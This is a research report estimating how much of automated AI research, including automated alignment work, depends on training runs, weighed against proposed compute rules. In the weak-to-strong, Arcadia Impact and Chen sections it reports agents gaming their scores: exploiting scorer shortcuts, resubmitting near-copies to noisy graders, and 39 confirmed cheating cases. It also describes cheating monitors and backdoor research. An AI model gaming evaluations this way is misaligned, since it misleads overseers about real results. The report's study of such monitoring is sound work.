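They also did little to slow the project. Athanor runs jobs in the background and wakes an agent when a result arrives, so each agent can have several experiments in progress. Zhou and colleagues found that GPUs sat idle waiting for an agent for less than 1% of the GPU-hours. Agents that thought twice as fast would therefore have finished the project hardly any sooner, but agents with better ideas might have finished sooner if they had needed fewer runs.

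Reasoning can matter far more than its share of the hours suggests. About ten hours into the campaign, one agent noticed that its fine-tuned model often got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most likely next token, as most of the tests required. GRPO did not fix this because it trained the model on answers chosen with some randomness, which rarely looped. Within a few minutes, the agent wrote a new version of the training program that produced a quarter of the answers without randomness. The model's score rose from 49.7 to 57.3 after further training on a rebuilt set of problems, and the other three agents adopted the change within hours.

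Under Version 4 (no training), an agent could still have diagnosed such a fault in a published model but could not have tested the fix.

A controlled experiment on MLE-bench, the set of 75 Kaggle contests from the census, also suggests that brief reasoning has large effects. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) changed the instructions of two agent systems so that their first ideas for each contest would be similar instead of varied. On 22 contests, the share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points for one system and 8.4 for the other. Coming up with ideas takes agents little time. According to *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), systems that automate a whole research project either generate ideas in a brief step before the experiments or mix this work in with the experiments.

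### What the GPUs were doing

The Athanor team had 3,315 GPU-hours available, and jobs occupied the GPUs for 3,086 of them. The table lists the approximate hours for each use, calculated from the published percentages, and shows how Version 4 applies to it.

| Use | Share of available GPU-hours | GPU-hours | Under Version 4 (no training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40% | 1,330 | Forbidden |
| Other training, such as fine-tuning | 14% | 460 | Forbidden |
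| Sampling | 17% | 560 | Allowed in itself, but almost all of it produced training data for self-distillation |
| Evaluation | 22% | 730 | Allowed in itself, but there would be no new models to evaluate |
| No job | 7% | 230 | Unaffected |

Sampling and evaluation, both forms of inference, together make up 39% of the available GPU-hours, but almost none of that work would remain under Version 4. The agents could still have measured the base model and analysed its mistakes. At the campaign's average of about 2.9 GPU-hours per full evaluation, they could also have run more than a thousand evaluations of published models on their GPUs, but that would have been a different research project.

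The 54% counted as training also includes inference, because each step of GRPO begins with the model writing answers and changes the weights only afterwards. The step cannot continue until the longest answer is complete, and these delays left GPUs almost idle for 155 GPU-hours. Zhou and colleagues count the whole job as training and don't separate the writing from the weight updates, so the GPUs spent less than 54% of the time changing weights.

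Merging causes the opposite problem. Version 4 would forbid it, but a count of GPU-hours would miss it, because Zhou and colleagues list it at zero. Merging and a related trick, which moves the merged weights further from those of the base model, raised the best score among the final model's ancestors from 61.7 to 65.5.

According to the GPUs' readings, they were computing for about 75% of the available hours. Starting up jobs and evaluations took about 90 GPU-hours, and waits within GRPO account for part of the remaining idle time.

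The training steps that led directly to the final model used about 640 GPU-hours, a fifth of the total for all jobs. The rest includes the evaluations and all the experiments that didn't lead to that model. A more selective agent might have skipped some of those experiments.

### What the campaign cost

Zhou and colleagues price a GPU-hour at $3.49, the median rental price among 41 cloud providers. At that price, the GPUs cost about $10,800, including about $6,200 for training runs. The agents' own inference cost $1,074, according to Claude Code, or 9% of the campaign's total of about $11,800.

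Measured in the units from the first section, one campaign gives very different answers.

| Unit | What it measures here | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent time | Reasoning | 3.6% |
| Agent time | Waiting for jobs of any kind | 87% |
| Money | Agents' inference | 9% |
| Money | Training runs | 53% |
| GPU-hours | Training runs, out of the hours that jobs held | 58% |
| Tasks | The project needs new training runs | 100% |

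Zhou and colleagues don't report how many tokens the agents spent on starting and watching training runs. They also don't report how much of the 87% was waiting for training and how much was waiting for sampling or evaluation, so 87% can't be taken as the share of agent time during which a training run was in progress.

The hours come from the system's own records and are reliable for this campaign. The shares of money also depend on prices. If GPUs cost half as much, inference would make up about 17% of total spending instead of 9%. A team allowed to pay for training data generated by a stronger model would also spend more on tokens.

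The set-up also affects the shares. The agents had 32 GPUs around the clock, and their goal gave them no reason to save GPU time. Zhou and colleagues ran only one campaign under these conditions. It used four copies of the same agent model, which shared too much work to count as independent repeats.

The best score rose from 16 to about 60 for the first $2,400, and the last six points cost about $8,000. A campaign that stopped at $2,400 would have kept nearly nine tenths of the improvement for about a fifth of the money. A limit on a project's total compute could therefore reduce progress much less than it reduces GPU-hours, at least when the aim is a higher test score. If the aim were to learn which of two similar methods is better, the late, expensive runs might matter most.

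### How large and frequent the runs were

A Version 2 size cap set at MIRI's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP would not have stopped any single run. The largest entry in the final model's history, five rounds of GRPO by one agent, took 151 GPU-hours, or at most about 5 × 10^20 FLOP at an H100's peak speed. All the campaign's training would total at most about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, so two such campaigns might exceed the cap if it applied to a laboratory's total.

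Version 1 (no successor) would allow the campaign, since nobody would replace Claude Opus 5.5 with a model of 4 billion weights. The campaign's records are harder to classify. Zhou and colleagues point out that a complete log of an agent's decisions and their results could serve as training data for models that do research. An assistant that works only on small models could therefore help to train its own successor, if its developer trained the successor on the log.

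Launch frequency matters most for Version 3 (human launch). The team started 500 jobs in 104 hours, on average one every 12 minutes, day and night. Under Version 3, a person would have had to start each job that was a training run.

### Ten weeks with one experiment at a time

Other logs contain less detail, but they cover very different ways of working. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), a single agent was the only researcher on an image-recognition problem for about ten weeks. It had to improve a neural network that compares the features it detects in an image but may not use attention to compare different places in it. The agent could run only one experiment at a time. After submitting a job to a shared computing cluster, it ended its turn and resumed when the job was over.

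The agent tested about 100 ideas in roughly 150 jobs, which used around 2,400 GPU-hours. Safdar and Saadeldin estimate that about 90% of the project's elapsed time went to queueing for the cluster or training. That leaves 10%, or about a week, for everything else, including the agent's reading, reasoning and programming.

This 90% and the 87% in Athanor measure different things. The 90% is the researchers' own approximation and combines training with queueing, while the Athanor figure comes from timed records and covers waiting for every kind of job. A busier cluster would raise the 90% without any change in the research, so it can't serve as an estimate of training's share.

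The study does show that this kind of research depends heavily on training. In the first phase, only 2 of 42 ideas changed the model's code, and the others adjusted settings. After the agent gained access to research papers and permission to edit the code, 16 of 21 ideas changed it. Both kinds of idea needed a new training run, because the only way to judge a change to the network was to train the changed version.

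Among jobs that lasted at least five minutes, the median took about 2.5 hours and the longest around six days. A few long runs on a large image collection raised the average to about 18 GPU-hours. A strict cap on run size could leave most of these experiments alone and still remove much of the GPU use. But a cap at MIRI's threshold would have had no effect, since even an H100 running at peak speed for the whole ten weeks would perform less than 10^22 FLOP.

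### Many short runs

Agents on a tight deadline launch training far more often. In *1GC-7RC*, Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026) gave seven coding agents seven machine-learning tasks, with one GPU and between 40 and 120 minutes for each. Six of the tasks required training a model from scratch. Each agent tried every task five times, for a total of 245 attempts with an average time limit of one hour.

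Claude Opus 4.7 launched the fewest training scripts, with a median of 5 to 8 depending on the task. Qwen 3.6+ often launched 20 to 30 on the heaviest tasks. In one attempt at predicting whether molecules inhibit HIV, it launched 36 in an hour, all using the same basic type of network. Across the tasks, Opus improved on the supplied solutions by an average of 30% and Qwen by 19%. Kampa and colleagues found a negative correlation between the number of scripts and the overall score.

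Seven agents are too few to show that launching fewer scripts causes better results, since the stronger models may be better at choosing experiments and building networks. The result does show that the number of launches is a poor measure of how much research an agent gets done. If a rule halved the number of launches, the amount of research lost would depend on which launches the agent gave up.

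Agents don't necessarily spend their whole time limit on training either. GPT-5.5 used about half of its time on average. It often trained two to four small models side by side, combined their predictions and stopped once the combination scored well. The other agents usually used all of their time, but Kampa and colleagues' main results don't separate training from programming and planning.

The MLE-bench study by Audran-Reiss and colleagues is much larger. It covers 11,000 attempts by agents built on six language models, which produced 1.2 million search nodes and used 264,000 GPU-hours. A node is one version of the agent's Python program. The agent creates a node when it drafts a first solution, fixes an error or improves a working solution.

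Dividing the totals gives 24 GPU-hours and about 109 nodes per attempt, or 13 minutes per node. Only part of that time is training, since some programs crash before they train anything, and the time probably includes the language model's work on the next version. The total of 264,000 GPU-hours is probably the time set aside for the agents, whether or not they used it. *ScienceFlow* (2026) gives MLE-bench's standard budget as 24 hours on one GPU, and 11,000 attempts at exactly 24 hours each make 264,000.

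The kinds of model in the study make it even less clear what counts as a training run. One of the agent systems, AIDE, chose either decision trees or a common type of image network in 70% of its first drafts. Decision-tree software learns a series of yes-or-no questions from data, often on an ordinary processor while the GPU sits idle. Fitting the trees produces a new model from data without adjusting neural-network weights. The strict form of Version 4 would forbid it, and the lenient form might allow it if the trees counted as a small analysis tool.

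| Log | Experiments | GPU-hours | Pace | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 500 jobs | 3,086 | About 5 jobs an hour, four agents together | System records; the dollar figures assume a rental price |
| Safdar and Saadeldin | About 150 jobs | About 2,400 | About 2 jobs a day | Rounded totals; the 90% is an estimate |
| Kampa and colleagues | Median of 5 to 8 training scripts per attempt (Opus 4.7) | At most about 245, for all agents | Up to 36 scripts in an hour | Script counts from saved files; GPU-hours calculated here from the time limits |
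| Audran-Reiss and colleagues | 1.2 million nodes | 264,000 | 4 to 5 nodes an hour per attempt | Totals that probably reflect the time allowed |

Only the Athanor log separates training from other uses of the GPUs. The other sources are better evidence of how often agents run experiments, which ranges from two jobs a day to one script every two minutes. That rate depends heavily on design choices, such as the time limit and the number of experiments an agent may run at once.

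### When the design decides the mix

Some automated researchers have to train a model in every round. In autoresearch, a program that Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, an agent works on the training code for a small language model, using a single GPU. In each round, it changes the code, trains a new model and measures that model's score. A ban on training would stop the agent in the first round, even if it spent most of its time thinking.

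The AI Scientist, from Sakana AI, covers more of the research process. It proposes an idea, writes and runs the experiments, and reports the results in a paper. Proposing the idea and writing the paper require no training runs, and the experiments could in principle use a frozen model. Whether a project needs training therefore depends on its topic, so the share of work spent on training in one topic would be a poor guide to the share in another.

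The rules of a comparison between such systems can also determine their mix of work. *FML-bench* tested two versions of the AI Scientist, autoresearch and three other systems on 18 machine-learning tasks. Each system ran three times per task, with 100 optimisation steps per run and GPT-5.4 as the language model. Equal budgets make the comparison fair, but because the test fixed the number of steps, it can't show how many experiments each system would have chosen to run.

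### Agents that leave the weights alone

Agents can also do long projects that involve little or no training. Zhou and colleagues mention several groups of agents that improve the software around a model while its weights stay fixed. Some rewrite their own code or the program through which a language model uses tools. Others make inference faster, and in one case agents worked on the service that runs the GLM models from the Chinese developer Z.ai. These projects use computing power to run a model or program and check whether the new software works better.

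A smaller example comes from Kampa and colleagues' task of labelling every pixel in a photograph. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won by having its model process each image three times, once as it was and twice as a mirror image, and averaging the answers. This improves the predictions without changing the model's weights, but the agent had trained the model beforehand, so the task still depended on training.

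Zhou and colleagues don't report how the hours and costs of the fixed-weight projects were divided, so there is no breakdown to compare with Athanor's. But the projects show that Version 4 would leave automated researchers with substantial work, much of it capability work like the kernel and scaffolding tasks in RE-Bench.

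## How much training do automated alignment researchers do?

In the August 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues, training runs took between about 5% and 60% of the agents' time, depending on how much of each run's time limit they used and how early they stopped. Every method that received a score was a trained model, so the results depended completely on training. An earlier Anthropic study and two of three projects at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, also centred on training.

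### One round of research

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, version on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog) describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to repair ten known failures in small target models. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 ran in parallel for up to 48 hours.

1. Literature review: before the agents start, four copies of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, search the web and write a shared survey of known methods, with instructions for reproducing them.
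2. Proposal: each agent reads the survey and the leaderboard, searches again, ranks a few candidate methods and picks one.
3. Mini-paper: the agent describes the method, its data and its training settings, with at least five references. The system freezes this text before training, so the agent can't rewrite its reasoning to fit the result.
4. Code check: a monitor, also based on Opus 4.8, rejects code that uses benchmark data or copies answers from the agent or a larger model. A second monitor checks that the code matches the mini-paper.
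5. Training: the approved program trains the target model on one H200 GPU for up to about 30 minutes.
6. Evaluation: a separate program loads the new weights and runs three to five safety benchmarks and three tests of general ability.
7. Sharing: the agent posts its score and code to a forum and leaderboard that all five agents can read. It then begins the next round in a fresh session, with a file of notes from earlier rounds.

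Only the fifth step trains anything. Evaluation is inference, and the other steps consist of reading, writing and programming.

### What the agents achieved

A method's score on each benchmark is the fraction it closes of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result. For example, raising the result from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, scores 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if even one benchmark fails to improve.

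The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking). The gains carried over to unseen benchmarks and larger models, but the repaired models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The test of general ability could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, with up to eight hours per idea. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and Chen's team used each idea to train a target model three times. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures.

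The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, so the comparison reflects both who did the research and whether they could learn from training runs. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest, and they point out that choosing the best of about 150 noisy scores overstates the agents' performance.

On average, the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. Behavioural audits of four methods for each of two failures suggest that the later gains mattered even less than the scores indicate. For prompt injection, where a lower audit score is safer, the untrained model scored 8.7, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 2.5 and the winner scored 2.1. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but limiting the number of training runs might have reduced the agents' progress much less than banning training.

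### Estimating the share of time

Each method trained on one GPU, so if 150 methods each used their full half-hour, training took 75 GPU-hours. Five agents working for 48 hours make 240 agent-hours. If each agent waited for its methods to finish training, training filled 31% of the agents' time.

A chart of active working time in the PDF edition of Chen and colleagues' paper suggests that most runs ended well before 48 hours, which would raise the share of time spent on training. But 30 minutes was a limit, and many training jobs were probably shorter, which would lower the share. The agents' winning method for deception trained on about 2,000 to 2,600 short examples and fitted "well within" the limit. The person who proposed a similar idea expected the weight updates to take only a few minutes and the target model to spend most of the half-hour writing its own training examples.

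| Assumption | Training GPU-hours | Agent-hours | Training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes per method, agents work 48 hours | 75 | 240 | 31% |
| 30 minutes per method, agents stop after 24 hours | 75 | 120 | 63% |
| 5 minutes per method, agents work 48 hours | 12.5 | 240 | 5% |
| 5 minutes per method, agents stop after 24 hours | 12.5 | 120 | 10% |

The number of methods is also uncertain. The ten main runs produced 1,601 methods, an average of 160 per failure, but only 44 for reward hacking. Some may have been proposed but never trained. In a side experiment on jailbreaks, three teams proposed 1,188 methods and trained and scored 453 of them. If the same fraction applied to the main runs, the 31% would fall to 12%. However, Chen and colleagues describe the roughly 150 methods per failure as scored. Any trial runs that agents made while fixing their code would raise the share.

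Training probably took a smaller share of the budget than the 53% it took in the Athanor campaign. The agents' inference cost about $4 an hour, or $960 for 240 agent-hours. At Athanor's rental price of $3.49 per GPU-hour, 75 hours of training would cost about $260, or 21% of the combined $1,220. This estimate excludes the GPUs used for evaluation.

The individual runs were tiny. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so a half-hour run on one uses at most 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, about 1/5,600 of the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. All 1,601 methods together would use less than a third of the threshold. Version 3 (human launch) would be a greater burden, because a person would have to start a run every 19 minutes for two days to keep one team of five agents at full speed.

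Chen and colleagues also ran two much larger searches, on models with 32 billion and 72 billion weights. In each search, 12 agents had eight H100s apiece for a week, a total of about 16,100 GPU-hours. The agents submitted 341 trained models in one search and 227 in the other, an average of about 47 and 71 GPU-hours per submission, including idle time. A run of that size would be far below MIRI's threshold of about 2,800 H100-hours. But a cap on each project's total computation could stop the search, because its processors could perform almost six times the threshold amount at peak speed.

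### Why the dependent share is 100%

In this experiment, a method was defined as a program that trains the target model and returns the new weights. Of the 1,601 methods, 901 relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning and 448 on preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. Another 220 used self-distillation and two used reinforcement learning. The remaining 30 methods merged models, which Version 4 (no training) also forbids.

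The agents could also have used activation steering or changed how the model picks its next word, both of which can leave the weights unchanged. About a quarter of the methods added steering to one of the main techniques. The winning method for sycophancy, for instance, steered the model away from flattery to produce cleaner answers, then trained it to give those answers without steering.

Under Version 4, the agents could still have surveyed the literature, written proposals and tested steering on its own. But they could not have found out which training method worked, and that was hard to predict. In a separate set of sycophancy runs, agents restricted to supervised fine-tuning closed 4.5% of the gap, even with a free choice of data. Agents that could also use self-distillation closed 18.7%, and those with no restriction on methods closed 26.4%. Each figure comes from one run, so the sizes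 of the differences are unreliable.

### Training a model stronger than the assistant

The main experiment used a strong assistant to repair much weaker models. Chen and colleagues also tried the reverse, with Claude Sonnet 5 correcting all ten failures in an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint scored slightly higher than Sonnet, 158 to 156, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of capability that combines results from many benchmarks. It had not yet been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

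Sonnet could create training data but could not change the training method. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, while the released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%. The comparison probably favours Sonnet, because it optimised its solutions for the same kind of audit that produced the final scores. The comparison also covers only the ten failures, so it doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of the alignment training.

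This test breaks Version 1 (no successor) if the rule covers training data, because Sonnet, the assistant, wrote the data for a target model stronger than itself. Read literally, the rule might still allow the test. Chen and colleagues do not report who or what started the training runs, and if a person did, Sonnet shaped a stronger model without training it. This is the loophole in Version 1 described in the first section.

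The distinction matters because once Claude is better at alignment research than the best humans, Anthropic might want it to align its stronger successors directly. Version 1 would let Claude develop methods on small models but forbid it from applying them to the models that most need them. Human researchers could still apply them.

Version 4 forbids the test. Version 3 would have required a person to start each run, about one every 70 minutes, if nobody was doing so already. A size cap at MIRI's threshold would probably have allowed the runs. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, but even if the model had a trillion weights and each example had 1,000 tokens, one pass through the 2,400 examples would take about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/700 of the threshold.

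### A weak teacher and a strong student

Anthropic's earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), gave agents the single problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weaker model, which had half a billion weights, labelled the training examples. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which the Athanor agents also trained.

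The score was the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

A student scores 0 if it does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have after learning from correct labels. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, using about 800 agent-hours and $18,000 for computing and inference.

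The result only partly carried over to other settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on programming. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, but the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

Each fine-tuning run took less than two hours, but Wen and colleagues don't report how many runs the agents launched, so training's share of the 800 hours can't be calculated. The project spent about $22 per agent-hour, compared with $4 for inference in the August study. If the April agents' inference cost about the same, roughly four fifths of the money went to computing jobs, which included both training and tests. One method that scored 0.93 involved training 16 versions of the student and combining their predictions.

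Training was optional here under the rule the second section uses for benchmarks, because agents submitted predictions and not a model. Agents exploited this. On mathematics, one agent ignored the teacher after noticing that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. On programming, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge. Wen and colleagues disqualified such entries because the research question was how to train the student, so a version of the study without training would need a different research question.

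### Arcadia Impact's three projects

Arcadia Impact uses teams of four to six Claude agents for alignment research. A typical run lasts about 16 hours and produces a couple of hundred submissions, each scored by a test that the agents are not supposed to see.

In the first project, the agents taught a model invented associations between items, such as red, a dog and a triangle. Given some of the items in a bundle, the model had to supply the rest. This required training, but not every submission was useful research. One agent decided that the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-copies in a row, hoping for a lucky result. A count of training runs would include each of these as a separate experiment.

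In the second project, agents had to fine-tune models to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour with a secret trigger, that would survive later fine-tuning. The evaluator then fine-tuned each submitted model again to see whether the backdoor remained. Version 3 would therefore require a person to start the tests as well as the experiments. Version 4 would forbid both the experiments and the tests, even if someone outside the project supplied a model that already had a backdoor.

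Arcadia considers this the most successful of its three runs. The agents reached the maximum on the original score almost immediately, so they invented harder tests and used those to improve their methods.

The third project involved no model training. The agents had to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers had absorbed their opinions from Claude, and a language model graded the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. The agents had worked out that the grades were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text. A second attempt with a different Claude model had much the same result, although one agent collected new data from an online forum after a restart. The noisy grades and the predetermined conclusion probably explain the failure better than the lack of training does.

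| Project | What earns the score | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Ten alignment failures (August) | A trained model's behaviour | Required |
| Sonnet 5 and the Opus 4.8 checkpoint (August) | A trained model's behaviour | Required |
| Weak-to-strong supervision (April) | Predictions | Optional by the scorer, required by the research question |
| Arcadia: invented associations | A model's accuracy on unseen data | Required |
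| Arcadia: lasting backdoors | A backdoor that survives more fine-tuning | Required, including for the test |
| Arcadia: blog post | A language model's grade | None |

### Did the need for a score select for training?

Both Anthropic teams chose tasks that a program could score. Anthropic acknowledges that, for the April study, it deliberately picked a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are much less neat. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public benchmarks. They also argued that this was safer, because an agent's mistakes are more dangerous when only fallible human judgement can catch them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes the same argument.

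But an agent's work can also be scored without training a model. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents could work on AI control, which tests whether a set of safeguards can contain a model that is trying to cause harm. An agent could redesign the safeguards, run them against a simulated attacker and see whether they caught more attacks, all without changing any model's weights. They also suggest a system that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test.

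The agents in these studies trained models because they were scored on making a model behave better, and training is the most direct way to do that. If they had been scored on finding or detecting failures instead, their projects could have involved no training. The 100% figure in the August study therefore applies to automated repair of models and can't be generalized to all automated alignment research.

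### Automated alignment work with fixed weights

The August study relied on systems that do no training. The most developed is Petri, an open-source tool for behavioural audits. A researcher writes a short instruction naming a failure, such as giving in to a disguised harmful request. One language model, the auditor, invents a scenario and talks to the target model for one or more turns. Another model, or a second copy of the same one, reads the conversation and rates the worst behaviour in it from 1 to 10.

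In the two large searches, every trained model went through 548 such conversations, for a total of about 310,000. These audits depended on training, but Petri works equally well on any published model. Version 4 would let agents write new scenarios, search for failures, compare existing models, and try to fix what they found with prompts, filters or steering.

Monitoring also needed only inference. After each run, a program split the record of an agent's work into pieces, and a language model summarised each piece and rated it for suspected cheating. Opus 4.8 then read the flagged records in full and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly attempts to get a better score by entering the same model again.

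Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, offers similar tasks. An agent can change an input, read the activations of a fixed model and check its explanation against new inputs. The April agents did some of this in preparation for a training run. In one method, they examined how the untrained student represented each example to judge which of the teacher's labels to trust. Version 4 would allow that analysis, or at least the parts that fit nothing larger than a small probe. But the agents used it to choose data for fine-tuning, and they were scored on the fine-tuned student.

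## Which kinds of alignment research need training, and which can use fixed models?

Between about 37% and 54% of recent AI safety research probably needs at least one new training run, compared with 90% of the tasks in research-agent benchmarks. The range comes from two surveys of the field, combined with rough assumptions about each kind of work. Evaluation and theory need little training, while repairing a model's behaviour nearly always requires it. Interpretability falls in between, because researchers don't change the model they study but often train other networks to analyse it.

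### Work that leaves the model unchanged

Behavioural evaluation means putting a model in a situation and rating what it does. Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. Both normally need only inference, so either form of Version 4 (no training) would leave them almost intact. The main loss would be red-teaming in which researchers train a second model to write the attacks.

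*BLOOM-WILT* (2026) compares ways of drawing out unwanted behaviour from four published models with roughly 3 to 4 billion weights each. An auditor model writes 100 scenarios for each behaviour, plays them out with the target model and rates the responses from 0 to 10. The auditing software can access only the target's inputs and next-token probabilities, not its weights or activations. A small local auditor performed about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6, so this research can be cheap.

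Studying the audits themselves also needs only inference. A model may behave differently if it realises it is being tested, so some researchers give the auditor outside material to make its scenarios more realistic. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tests this approach by giving transcripts to the auditor in Petri, the auditing tool used in Anthropic's August study. The results can depend on what the auditor receives.

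Monitoring research develops software that watches a model in use. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* describes the general aim as building defences on top of a model that may be unsafe. The watched model stays fixed, but the monitor may need training. The strict form of Version 4 allows an existing language model with a prompt as the monitor, and the lenient form also allows a small probe. Neither allows fine-tuning a language model as a monitor.

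Theory usually involves no AI model. In February 2026 (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*), the UK's AI Security Institute awarded grants to 60 alignment projects. One grant went to Ben Van Roy, who will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system (Stanford MS&E, *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*). Version 4 would not affect that work.

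Some theoretical research needs experiments. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a project by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli on a new optimiser, the procedure that calculates how to change a model's weights during training. They want training to follow a known probability distribution, which would make its results easier to predict. Version 4 would let an AI assistant help with the mathematics as long as the project never tested the optimiser on a model.

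### Work that changes weights

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. Many of these models show emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three such models, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports advice. On 168 prompts outside those subjects, with eight answers to each, the models gave misaligned answers 27%, 35% and 27% of the time, respectively.

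Making a model organism takes little compute. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), each one was a LoRA adapter that took 20 to 75 minutes to train on one GPU. At an H100's peak speed, 75 minutes is about 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP, less than 1/2,000 of the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. Training can also require very little data. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) produced sycophantic models from about 20 examples and reward-hacking models from about 1,000.

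But researchers need many of these short runs. The consistency-training study covered four kinds of flaw and repeated each configuration five times on models with 7 to 20 billion weights, so each base model that received all four needed 20 launches. For models with 70 billion weights, the researchers had the resources for only one run per configuration. Version 3 (human launch) would delay every run until a person started it, while a cap at MIRI's threshold would not affect these runs.

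Post-training fixes start with a flawed model and train it to behave better. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* merges a harmful adapter into the model, then trains a new adapter on good examples with the same settings. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) puts a 14-billion-parameter model through three consecutive fine-tuning phases to test whether misalignment and its repair are robust.

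Researchers usually need an evaluation to judge whether a fix works. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tests a training method meant to teach useful skills without teaching harmful habits. In two of its set-ups, an auditor runs 20 10-turn conversations with a trained model and looks for the unwanted trait on subjects the training data didn't cover. The researchers then pool the most worrying prompts from several models and try them on every model, including one with no fine-tuning.

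At AI developers, fixing a safety problem may involve a full training programme. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developer trained a separate safety model from the same pretrained checkpoint as its main model, with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then trained a final model to learn from both. The safety work therefore changed weights at least twice, first to train the safety model and then to transfer what that model had learned to the final one.

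Version 4 would leave only repairs that don't change a model's weights, such as prompts, filters and steering. The *Inference-time* entry in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists steering's assumptions, including that alignment is a superficial feature of a model and that zero-shot deception is hard. If those assumptions are wrong, steering may hide a flaw without removing it.

Research on filtering pretraining data requires the largest runs. A filter removes harmful or unwanted text before the model learns from it, so a full test means pretraining one model with the filter and another without it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that filtering out discussion of AI added little once the training text included extra positive examples of AI behaviour. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied when safety data enters the run and found benefits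 in ordinary use from adding it at the start or after 20% of the run.

Training a model with 7 billion weights on about 240 billion tokens takes 10^22 FLOP, so Version 2 (size cap) could prevent realistic tests of pretraining methods. Tests on much smaller models would still be possible. Version 4 would let an agent build a filter from existing models and measure how much harmful text it catches, but not test whether the filter makes a model safer.

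Scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check, includes both fixed-model and training research. In debate, two models argue for different answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. Researchers can run debates with prompts alone or train the debaters. Weak-to-strong research always trains the stronger model, as in Anthropic's April study.

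The examples below illustrate each kind of work. They are not a sample.

| Kind of work | Example | What is trained | Left under strict Version 4 | Added by lenient Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural evaluation, red-teaming | *BLOOM-WILT* | Nothing; tests models of about 3 to 4 billion weights | Nearly all | Little |
| Monitoring | General case | Nothing, a probe or a classifier | Monitors built from prompts | Small probes |
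| Theory | Van Roy's model of misalignment | Nothing | Nearly all | Nothing |
| Model organisms | *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* | An adapter, in 20 to 75 minutes on one GPU | Study of published organisms | Small analysis tools |
| Post-training fixes | *An Emergent Mirage* | Adapters on a 14-billion-weight model, in three phases | Prompts, filters, averaged steering vectors | Fitted steering vectors |
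| Filtering of pretraining data | *Alignment Pretraining* | Models pretrained on different text | Building filters from existing models | Small classifiers |
| Scalable oversight | Anthropic's April study | A 4-billion-weight student, in under two hours per run | Debates between fixed models | Little |

### Interpretability and the tools it trains

Much interpretability research involves no fitting, so strict Version 4 permits it. Researchers can read activations, average them into steering vectors, or use the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to its intermediate activations.

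Probes and sparse autoencoders require fitting, and the compute needed varies widely. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three models with 2 to 9 billion weights. Training the 30 autoencoders for the largest model took 60 hours on two GPUs, or about 4 GPU-hours each. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), four autoencoders took 12 H100-hours each and another 12 took 3 H100-hours each, for a total of about 84 H100-hours.

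The second project spent 500 to 650 H100-hours testing saved copies of the autoencoders from different points in their training, six to eight times the 84 H100-hours it spent training them. Nearly all of that testing depended on the training, since the autoencoders were new. As in the Athanor campaign, training's share of GPU time greatly understates the work that a ban would remove.

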